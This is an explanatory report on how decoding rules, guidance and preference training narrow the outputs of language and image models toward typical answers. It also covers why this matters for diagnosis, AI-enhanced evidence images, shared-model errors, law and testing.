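Training gives a model its probabilities, but a separate rule turns them into an output. In the earlier experiment with blurry cats and dogs, changing only this rule more than tripled the number of cats.

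One common setting for language models is the temperature, *T*. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. At *T* = 0.5, it squares each probability, so 80% and 20% become 0.64 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.68, gives about 94% and 6%.

| Temperature | 80% dogs, 20% cats become | A 1-in-1,000 outcome with one alternative becomes |
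|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% and 33% | 1 in 33 |
| 1 | 80% and 20% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 94% and 6% | 1 in a million |
| 0.25 | 99.6% and 0.4% | 1 in a trillion |
| 0 | 100% and 0% | never |

A temperature of 0 means greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token. Xie and Xie note that developers often set the default temperature below 1 to make results more reliable.

The effect accumulates because the program applies the temperature at every token. If an unusual story depends on three choices that each have a 20% chance at a temperature of 1, the story has a 0.8% chance at that temperature but only a 0.02% chance at 0.5.

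Truncation removes unlikely tokens completely. Top-*k* sampling keeps a fixed number of the likeliest tokens. Top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest set of the likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. If three tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, top-*p* with a threshold of 90% removes the third and rescales the first two to 84% and 16%.

If models give too much probability to nonsense, as LeBrun and colleagues found, sampling from the full distribution will sometimes produce it. Lowering the temperature or truncating the distribution reduces the nonsense, but also reduces sensible answers that are equally improbable.

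### Guidance in image models

Image generators often use classifier-free guidance to make pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the program calculates one direction of change with the prompt and one without it. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, write the combination as

guided direction = (1 − *w*) × direction without prompt + *w* × direction with prompt

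When *w* is 1, the program follows the prompt's direction. Larger values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. This approximately raises the image's fit to the prompt to a higher power, which *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes as sharpening the distribution around its main clusters. Suppose two kinds of picture are equally common overall, but one is twice as likely to have the caption "nurse". Without extra guidance, that kind appears twice as often as the other for the prompt "nurse". If guidance raises the fit to the third power, it appears eight times as often.

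Jin and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which the images form bell-shaped clusters, and find three stages:

1. While the image is still mostly noise, guidance speeds its movement toward the weighted average of all the clusters that fit the prompt.
2. As the image takes shape, it settles into one cluster. Rare clusters still attract images that are near them, but the first stage has left few images there.
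3. Near the end, guidance moves images in the same cluster closer together, so their details vary less.

Their tests on real image models agreed with this. Strong guidance reduced overall variety when applied early in the process and variation in the details when applied late. Changing the strength over time improved both quality and variety.

### Steering toward rare images

Researchers can also use guidance to generate rare images more often. Early methods used a classifier to steer generation away from images it recognized easily, as Um and colleagues explain in *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models* (2024). They instead score an image by how much it changes when a model adds noise and then removes it in one step. In the face dataset they used, images with glasses or hats tend to score high because the model often fails to restore those items. Their method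 then steers new images toward high scores.

Steering toward rare features increased the share of unusual images, including in a set of medical scans. Unusual scans could help train diagnostic models on rare conditions. But steering can't restore the particular feature that a blurred photograph of someone has lost, because it adds no evidence about that person.

An image may also be rare in an irrelevant way. *RAIGen* (2026) tested this kind of steering on a prompt about a profession and found that it more than doubled the presence of animals. What is rare for a model may also be ordinary in the world. Park and Um (2026) give the example of a dog on a white background in *Beyond Generative Priors*. They measure rarity with a separate model trained on a much broader collection of images, and the pictures it rated rarest in a standard test set included many ostriches and stealth aircraft. Their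 method still measures rarity within a collection of images, though a larger one.

Steering is limited by what the generator can produce. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) found that steering too strongly made images less varied and less realistic. *Debias Anything* (2026) lets users describe an attribute in words and set its share of the output, without retraining the generator. It made faces with glasses easier to produce, but male nurses remained hard to get when the researchers used it with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

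## Does preference training make models fall back on one typical answer?

Preference training often makes a language model's answers to the same question more alike, possibly because the people who rate answers favor familiar ones. In several open models, however, more of the variety disappeared earlier, when the models learned from example answers. There is also little evidence that preference training makes models less accurate about unusual individuals, which is a different problem from too little variety.

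### Three kinds of collapse

The term "mode collapse" comes from image generators built by training two networks against each other, one to make images and the other to tell them from real ones. If the second network evaluates each image separately, the first can succeed by repeating a few convincing images. A generator trained on photographs of ten kinds of animals might produce only two kinds, not necessarily the most common ones.

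Researchers borrowed the term to describe language models that give nearly the same answer every time someone repeats a question. These models can usually still produce other answers, but rarely do.

"Model collapse" is a separate effect that happens when models train on text or images that earlier models generated. Skobelev and colleagues cite 2024 research by Ilia Shumailov and others in which repeated rounds of such training removed the tails of the original distribution.

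When models train on earlier models' outputs, a rare group can disappear by chance alone. Suppose each new model trains on 1,000 outputs of the previous one and reproduces each group's share exactly. A group that makes up 1 in 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample, and once it is absent, no later model can produce it. After ten rounds, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%. Adding real data in each round can bring the group back.

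### How ratings can narrow a model

Preference training often works like this:

1. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt.
2. A reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers that raters prefer.
3. The language model trains to get high scores without moving too far from its starting version.

In the third step, the model maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the starting model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The best solution balances the reward of each answer *y* against this penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative to zero:

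R(*y*) − β × [ln(π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)) + 1] + λ = 0

R(*y*) is the reward, and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) × exp(R(*y*)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add the assumption that raters reward familiar text as well as good answers. They measure familiarity by the log of the probability that the starting model gives an answer:

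R(*y*) = true reward + α × ln π_ref(*y*)

A positive α means that raters prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers. Putting this reward into the solution gives

π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true reward/β)

If two answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for both and cancels out. Suppose the starting model gives one of them 80% of the time and the other 20%, and α is twice β, so the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.512 and 0.008, which rescale to about 98.5% and 1.5%. Sampling the starting model at a temperature of one third would have the same effect, but preference training makes the change part of the model.

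### Do raters favor familiar text?

To test the assumption, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then measured how probable each answer was under two base models, which had learned to predict text but hadn't been trained as assistants. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero.

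Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or organization, though. Clearer, better organized text may also be more probable, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text could be a preference for good writing.

The estimates also don't determine how much a model narrows, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Using an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1 directly in the formula gives an exponent of 6.7. If raters instead respond to the average over a 100-token answer, the exponent is only about 1.06.

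A model's answers can also become less varied without any preference for familiar ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing the average reward itself pushes a model toward a single outcome, and that the KL penalty only resists this push.

A small preference among raters can be enough to make a model strongly favor one answer. Reward models commonly assume that the odds of raters preferring one answer to another are *e* raised to the difference in reward. If 55% of raters prefer one of two jokes, its reward is higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If the starting model tells both jokes equally often, the trained model would tell the preferred joke 55% of the time with a β of 1, matching the raters, and 88% of the time with a β of 0.1.

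### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. They reason that a model that favors typical responses will give one particular joke when asked for a joke, but a varied list when asked for a distribution, because a varied list is the most typical response to that request.

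The table gives average variety scores across the tested models, where 0 means all answers have the same meaning and 100 is the maximum.

| | One answer at a time | Several at once | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time, and in one comparison it recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. But 59% to 89% of the improvement in the table came from asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from asking for probabilities. In its test, GPT-4o could list up to 100 answers to simple questions with many possible answers. A plain request for all the answers had a coverage of 92.8%, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized sampling prompt.

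The method also makes models repeat character names like Elara and Elias less often. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models write stories with placeholders for the names, then propose several sets with probabilities. This reduced the chance that two characters share a name by 89% on average. Banning the most overused names worked less well, because the models started repeating other names and invented more unrealistic ones.

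A different prompt brings back much of the variety, so training can't have erased all of it. But more variety doesn't make any particular answer more accurate.

### When raters disagree

A single reward model has to combine the preferences of people who want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers about something other than the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms students who need the money.

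Suppose 80% of students would gain 1 point more from other advice than from advice about the grant, and 20% would gain 20 points more from the grant advice. On average, the grant advice is better by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But a comparison records only which advice a student prefers, not by how much, so the other advice wins 80% of the time. With a β of 0.1 and a starting model that gives both kinds equally often, the trained model would mention the grant about once in a million answers.

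Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the usual method ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The majority's choice wins when there are only two answers, but a compromise can win when there are more. If 51 people rank three answers A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A, then B has the highest Borda count, although a majority likes A best. A single reward can therefore favor either the majority's taste or an answer that few people dislike.

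Collecting more ratings from the same people doesn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of one score. Developers can tell from a wide range that people disagree, but they still have to decide what to do about it.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found signs of this problem in existing reward models. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions. The reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed about an answer. The match was also worse among answers that people rated about equally good, so training could favor one of these answers even though people rated the others about as highly.

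### The same answer from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for finding that different models give similar answers, but it also found that individual models often repeat themselves. Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked each model 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

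In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same question are bound to be somewhat similar. Even among pairs of answers that expressed clearly different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs from the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But without human answers to the same questions, nobody can say how much of the similarity is excessive.

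They also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, alongside many rarer comparisons. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the results for time overstate how similar the models' metaphors usually are.

One-word answers can be compared without measuring how similar they are. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only," usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95% for tools. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of the answers.

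People's answers vary more. For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models with a published study of US students from around 2004, using the first example each student wrote down. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students put oak first. For fruit, 14% put orange first, while orange made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers. The students were listing as many examples as they could, so the tasks weren't identical. They also came from one country, and a broader group would probably have varied more.

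The models' top answer was the one that occurs most often in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetables.

When asked for something unusual, models mostly give the same few answers. In an earlier version of the census with 44 models, asking for a fruit produced four different answers, and asking for an unusual fruit produced 12. But 44% of the answers to the second request were durian and 34% were rambutan. Models also tend to agree on a substitute when they avoid the most common answer without being asked to. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard.

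Models can fall back on one answer even when asked to choose at random. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, told seven models to choose at random among equivalent options. On the English text questions, the models chose their favorite option 23 to 57 percentage points more often than chance, on average. In the most extreme case, a model chose the same one of four options 97% of the time. The researchers had turned off step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped the models choose more randomly.

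### Which training stage narrows the answers?

None of these comparisons between finished models shows which part of training is responsible. For that, researchers use open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage. A typical sequence is:

1. Supervised fine-tuning: the base model trains on example answers, with the same likelihood loss as before.
2. Preference training, often by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.
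3. Reinforcement learning, often with automatic checks of whether an answer is correct.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows two versions of the open model Olmo 3 through these stages. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

| Share of the base model's variety left | Think version | Instruct version |
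|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 62% |
| After preference training | 34% | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety the most in both versions. Preference training then removed very little of the remaining variety from the Think version, but more than a third of it from the Instruct version.

The training examples probably explain much of the difference. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think version and trained on examples from more sources, which restored some of the lost variety. This fits the theory that likelihood training makes a model as varied as its data. Learning from two models' answers is also one round of the process that leads to model collapse.

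Six other versions skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning. They kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce variety much.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the decline remained in one set of programming problems and 83% in a test of following instructions. In creative writing, both final versions lost about 63% of their variety, but an automated judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

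Other measurements point to supervised fine-tuning too. In Parikh's tests of a larger Olmo model, the share of answers that matched the 105 models' most common answers rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after fine-tuning, then to 58% after preference training. "Serendipity" never appeared in 199 valid answers from the base model. It made up 14% of answers after fine-tuning, then fell to 7% after preference training and 2% after reinforcement learning.

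Fine-tuning may mostly strengthen favorites that the base model already has. Parikh found that the base models ranked the overall favorite first among the most popular answers in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this idea by adding metaphors to a small set of fine-tuning examples. With no examples about time, the model still most often compared time to a river. For each of five topics, adding a single metaphor that used the model's most common comparison raised that comparison's share to between 48% and 92% of the answers. Adding a single metaphor comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model kept writing about rivers. Repeating the sandwich metaphor five to seven times did change the model's answers, so fine-tuning can make a new comparison the most common one, but it takes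 more examples.

Preference training looks more important when researchers compare models with each other. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured the distance between the answers of Olmo 3 and those of Tülu 3, another open model, after each stage of training. The distance fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The effect of preference training also depends on the task. Skobelev and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change how varied answers were when models followed instructions.

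### Does less variety mean more errors about individuals?

The formula for familiarity describes many answers to one prompt. If the prompt describes a person in detail, an unusual answer can be the most likely one for that person. Raising the probabilities to a higher power then makes the model more likely to give that answer.

The dogs and cats show the difference. Suppose again that 80% of the animals are dogs, but a blurry picture fits a cat eight times as well as a dog. The animal is then two-thirds likely to be a cat. A model can exaggerate either what is likely given the picture or what is common overall:

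| | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probabilities | 33% | 67% |
| Cubing the probabilities given the picture | 11% | 89% |
| Counting the 80/20 prior three times | 89% | 11% |

Only the last row describes a pull toward the typical. The tests of raters' preferences measured how familiar an answer was given its prompt, which is the second-to-last row. Raters might also favor answers that are common overall, especially when they know nothing about the person described and the usual answer sounds more believable, but those tests don't separate the two preferences.

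The closest test with individuals is a simulation in *Verbalized Sampling*. Models were given descriptions of real people and played them in conversations with someone asking for a donation to charity. Asking the models for several replies, each with a probability, brought the distribution of donations closer to the real one. The distribution could improve even if the models were wrong about who donated. The experiment changed only the prompt, so it can't show the effect of preference training.

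The earlier test of copying misspelled sentences gives a little more evidence. In two model families, accuracy fell faster with size in versions trained to follow instructions or produce answers that raters prefer. This suggests that later training can strengthen a pull toward the typical, but the test doesn't separate the effect of preference training from that of supervised fine-tuning, and its results for misspelled words may not apply to people.

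A direct test would give the same model the same detailed cases before and after preference training, then count how many unusual cases it turned into typical ones and how many typical cases it turned into unusual ones. The stage comparisons above measured variety and sometimes accuracy, but not whether the errors tended toward the typical answer.

Preference training can't be the only cause, because models without it also pull atypical cases toward typical ones. PULSE turned cats into dogs with a generator trained only on pictures. The OPT language models, which had no preference training, favored the familiar version of the code even after the program had swapped two function names.

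## What follows for high-stakes uses?

In medicine, hiring and policing, people can easily overlook errors that make an unusual case look typical, because the output is plausible, average accuracy stays high and the errors affect only a few people. A human reviewer may miss them too, and a second institution may repeat them if it uses a similar model.

### How 95% accuracy can hide the problem

Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 95% of 10,000 people, but only 20% of the 200 who are atypical.

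| | People | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 9,800 | 9,460 | 340 | 96.5% |
| Atypical | 200 | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

The atypical cases make up 2% of the people but 32% of the errors. Yet if the model got every one of them wrong, its overall accuracy would fall only from 95% to 94.6%. In a test on 1,000 random people, chance alone often changes the measured accuracy by more than that.

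A random sample of 100 people has a 13% chance of containing no atypical cases. To measure the 20% to within about 10 percentage points, testers need around 60 atypical cases, which would take a random sample of about 3,000 people. Looking for atypical cases deliberately is usually cheaper.

Checking only the outputs that look unusual doesn't help much. Suppose a model diagnoses 200 atypical people, gets 40 right, and wrongly makes the other 160 look typical. A reviewer who checks only unusual diagnoses will see the 40 correct ones and miss all 160 errors. Similarly, if a model removes a lesion from a scan, the scan looks healthy, so this kind of review would miss it.

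### Do doctors catch the model's mistakes?

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's suggestions help doctors. The researchers first gave seven models 158 hospital admission records covering nine rare blood diseases. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, included the right disease among its ten suggestions 70.3% of the time. Then 28 doctors diagnosed five cases each, first alone, then with a model's ten suggestions, and finally with its reasoning as well.

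The model's list of suggested diseases significantly improved the diagnoses of doctors who weren't blood specialists, but not those of specialists. When the list didn't include the right disease, the doctors' answers often stayed the same or got worse, and reading the model's reasoning didn't help.

The study can't show how much harm the bad lists did. The odds that a doctor's answer failed to improve were about 46 times as high with a bad list as with a good one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to almost 5,900. A large ratio is unsurprising, because a list that omits the right disease can hardly help a doctor find it. The ratio also combines unchanged answers with worse ones, and the model misled doctors only where their answers got worse. The doctors rated the bad lists as less useful, but only after they had learned the true diagnosis.

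Doctors and models also tended to do poorly on the same records. The quality of the hospital's original diagnosis correlated at 0.57 with whether the models listed the right disease. The four diseases on which all the models did worst also had records with fewer telltale terms. A doctor's review is therefore less likely to catch a model's error than if their mistakes were independent.

Reviewers do better when they have evidence from a source other than the model. A doctor who was in the room can notice that an AI-written note omits an allergy, but someone who reads only the note can't.

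### When many institutions use similar models

When one institution gets someone wrong, that person can often try another. Suppose an atypical patient goes to three hospitals, and each hospital's model misses 80% of such patients. If the models' errors are independent, all three miss the patient 51% of the time (0.8³). If the hospitals share one model that always gives the same answer, the figure is 80%.

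In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that an arbitrary decision by an algorithm isn't normally a moral problem. It can become one when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because the same person may then be arbitrarily excluded again and again.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call this outcome homogenization in *Picking on the Same Person*. They measure it as

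homogenization = share of people whom every model fails / product of the models' failure rates

Independent errors would give a value of 1. For the atypical patients in the example, a shared model gives 0.80 / 0.51, or about 1.6.

In one experiment, researchers trained sets of models on US census data to predict outcomes such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. In some sets, all the models learned from the same people, while in others, each model learned from different people in the same population. Across this and similar experiments, overall error rates were nearly the same, but models with the same training data generally failed the same individuals more often. Comparisons between racial groups showed little of this effect, so an audit by race could have missed it.

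Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. On celebrity photographs, models built on a shared pretrained model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch on those photographs.

There is also evidence that language models share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If three models each give an event a 50% chance and it happens, all three were too low. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more informative measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

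In hiring, *Monocultural Biases* (2026) suggests that the training that developers use to make models' decisions better and more consistent may also make their biases more alike, particularly those about age. Testing each model separately wouldn't reveal this similarity.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend shared algorithms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten won't get one, whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. A shared algorithm changes who those ten are, but it doesn't necessarily make them more likely to come from a disadvantaged group. But this argument depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Nothing limits how many patients can get the right diagnosis, so a different model can help one patient without hurting another.

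Hedden and Raghavan also accept that using a single algorithm has drawbacks, even in hiring. It loses the benefit of combining different judgments, and it tends to favor familiar kinds of candidates over new kinds about whom there is more uncertainty. Combining several algorithms into one could solve this, but they aren't sure it is practical.

### Restored pictures as evidence

A photograph restored by a generative model can't reliably identify a stranger, because the model invents whatever the original doesn't show. In 2024, a Washington State judge excluded an AI-enhanced video from a murder trial, probably the first US ruling of its kind. The case, State v. Puloka, concerned a shooting that a bystander had filmed on a phone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*. The original ten-second video was already in evidence, and the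 defense wanted to show a sharpened version too.

The judge applied the Frye test, which depends on whether the relevant experts accept a method. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that the software was popular with filmmakers, but the judge decided that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, who hadn't accepted it. In the ruling, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024), the judge warned of "a confusion of the issues and a muddling of eyewitness testimony". A trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts.

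Outside court, nobody has to approve a picture before it spreads. After the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, a sheriff's office in Utah posted what it called a much clearer image of the suspect. DW's *Fact check* (2025) found that the skin was unnaturally smooth, the wrinkles were gone and the design on the shirt was distorted. Some people compared the image with the suspect's police photograph and claimed that the wrong man was under arrest. PolitiFact reports that the image had a watermark from xAI's chatbot Grok, and that the office later added that the image appeared to be AI-enhanced.

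In January 2026, people asked Grok to "unmask" the immigration agent who had shot Renee Good in Minneapolis. Grok produced a complete face, although the mask had hidden much of the real one. The picture spread along with a wrong name, and at least two unconnected men with that name became targets of public anger, according to MPR News' *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). It is unclear where the name came from, so the picture may not have caused the mistake.

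Later that month, immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed a nurse, Alex Pretti. A US senator then showed the Senate an AI-enhanced frame from a video of the shooting. One of the agents in the frame had no head. The Peninsula's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) reports that the image led some people to claim that Pretti was holding a weapon, when the real footage showed a phone. The senator's office said it hadn't realized the picture was altered.

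Police forces have also had to withdraw pictures. A sheriff in Martin County, North Carolina, stopped using AI to enhance photos of suspects after his office took down an altered image connected with a break-in (Weston, 2026, *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*). In Auckland, New Zealand, police used AI on a blurry photo of a recovered bass guitar, and the program put the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, on a $4,299 Fender. Readers noticed because the post gave the guitar's real make and price (News Wire, 2026, *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar*), but a picture of an unknown suspect comes with no such description to check it against.

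Only some of these errors clearly move toward the typical. Smooth skin is an example, since image models tend to make faces more attractive than real ones, but a headless agent is not. A Squier may be a more common bass than an expensive Fender, but one photograph isn't enough to establish why the program produced that logo.

An invented face could also mislead a face recognition search, which looks for similar faces in a database. The ACLU of Georgia describes at least seven wrongful arrests after police put a lookalike from such a search in a photo lineup, where witnesses picked the person who most resembled the suspect. The problem in those cases was face recognition, not restoration, but a search that starts from a restored photo would find people who look like the face the program invented.

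### Should people have a right to be an exception?

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) argues that good average accuracy isn't enough to justify harming a particular person. Before a court denies someone bail because of a risk score, for example, it should have good reason to think the score is suitable for that defendant. The more serious the possible harm, the more information about the person the rule should use, and the more certain the result should be.

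More information doesn't remove all uncertainty. Cen and Raghavan imagine someone predicting at birth whether a baby will grow up to commit murder. Even with every fact available at that moment, the prediction would be far too uncertain to justify locking the baby up. Adding details can also increase uncertainty, because fewer past cases match all of them.

A person wouldn't have to prove that the model was wrong to show that the right was violated. A defendant who is denied bail, for example, can't prove that she would have returned to court. A court that sentenced people by flipping a coin would violate the right even when the coin gave the correct sentence. A careful process can respect the right and still make mistakes, so disliking a decision wouldn't be enough to overturn it.

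Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure based on US employment discrimination law:

1. The person shows that the institution didn't properly consider the harm, her circumstances or the uncertainty.
2. The institution can answer that a better decision process would have cost too much or harmed others disproportionately.
3. The person can respond by proposing a workable alternative.

One objection is that exceptions can lower accuracy. Suppose the model in the earlier example refers 1,000 of the 10,000 people to human reviewers, including 150 of the 200 atypical ones, and the reviewers are right 80% of the time for typical and atypical people alike.

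| | Model alone | With referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Typical people diagnosed correctly (of 9,800) | 9,460 | 9,320 |
| Atypical people diagnosed correctly (of 200) | 40 | 130 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.0% | 94.5% |

Ninety more atypical people get the right diagnosis, but about 140 fewer typical people do. Referral is therefore worthwhile only if a mistake about an atypical person does at least 1.6 times as much harm as a mistake about a typical one. With these accuracies, referrals raise overall accuracy only when atypical people make up more than about 22% of those referred. Typical people would lose less accuracy if reviewers could also use the model's answer without relying on it too much.

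Exceptions can also invite favoritism. People with lawyers or connections are more likely to ask for one, and reviewers may be more sympathetic to people like themselves. Strict rules don't necessarily prevent this. Cen and Raghavan note that the US adopted mandatory minimum sentences partly to make sentencing more consistent, but that the minimums gave more power to prosecutors, who choose the charges. An institution can reduce the risk by using the same written criteria to refer people whether or not they ask, and by checking who gets exceptions.

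### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has a "high-risk" category that includes systems for hiring and credit scoring, some police systems and many medical devices. For these systems, it sets three relevant requirements:

- **Data:** Developers must use data that are sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for, and must look for biases and gaps.
- **Testing:** The documentation must cover accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used.
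- **Human review:** The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it.

Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, and those on products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so institutions need to check which date applies to their system.

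The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them, people can usually ask for human review and contest the result. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reconstructs scans. Its draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers show their data represent the intended patients, report performance for subgroups such as age and sex, and consider how well people work with the device. FDA guidance is not legally binding. Under US law, some software that advises doctors isn't a medical device, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Yu and colleagues' results are a reason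 not to assume that such a review will catch the errors.

These rules could miss the problem even if everyone followed them. Representative training data didn't stop PULSE from turning cats into dogs. Results by age, sex and race can also hide the errors. If the atypical 2% in the earlier example are spread evenly across these groups, the model will be about 95% accurate in every group.

### Tests before and during use

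The most basic test is to report accuracy separately for common, uncommon and rare cases, with the number of cases in each category. Testers should choose the categories before seeing the results. They should also check whether one well-known condition makes up most of a category, because a model may do well on that condition and badly on the others.

Testers should then count errors in both directions, as in the experiment with cats and dogs. Even the best possible guesses lean toward the typical when evidence is weak, so testers should repeat the count on cases where an expert with the same information can identify the unusual answer. If the errors still lean toward the typical, the model is probably giving too little weight to the evidence.

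Comparing a model with a simple baseline shows whether the model adds anything. For survey answers, the baseline can be the average of other people's answers to the same question. For identifying atypical patients, it can be a program that never flags anyone. If 2% of patients are atypical, that program is right 98% of the time. A model that is right 95% of the time is less accurate but may still be more useful if it finds some of the atypical patients.

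Unfamiliar cases should go to a person. Yu and colleagues suggest withholding a model's answer when its confidence is low and asking for more information or a manual review. But confidence scores can't make a model reliable on rare cases if it gets too few of them right. It therefore helps to refer cases based on the input as well, for example when a patient's findings match few of the cases the model was tested on. The institution should measure what share of atypical cases it refers and have experts review a random sample of the rest.

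Finally, the output should show which parts the program inferred. A summary can link each statement to a passage in the source, and a restored photograph should always appear beside the original. For an image, the program can also generate several versions and shade the areas where they differ, but this misses any detail it invents the same way every time. It is safer to label everything the camera or scanner did not record. If a mask covered someone's mouth, the program should mark the whole mouth as invented, even if it assigns a high probability to the shape.
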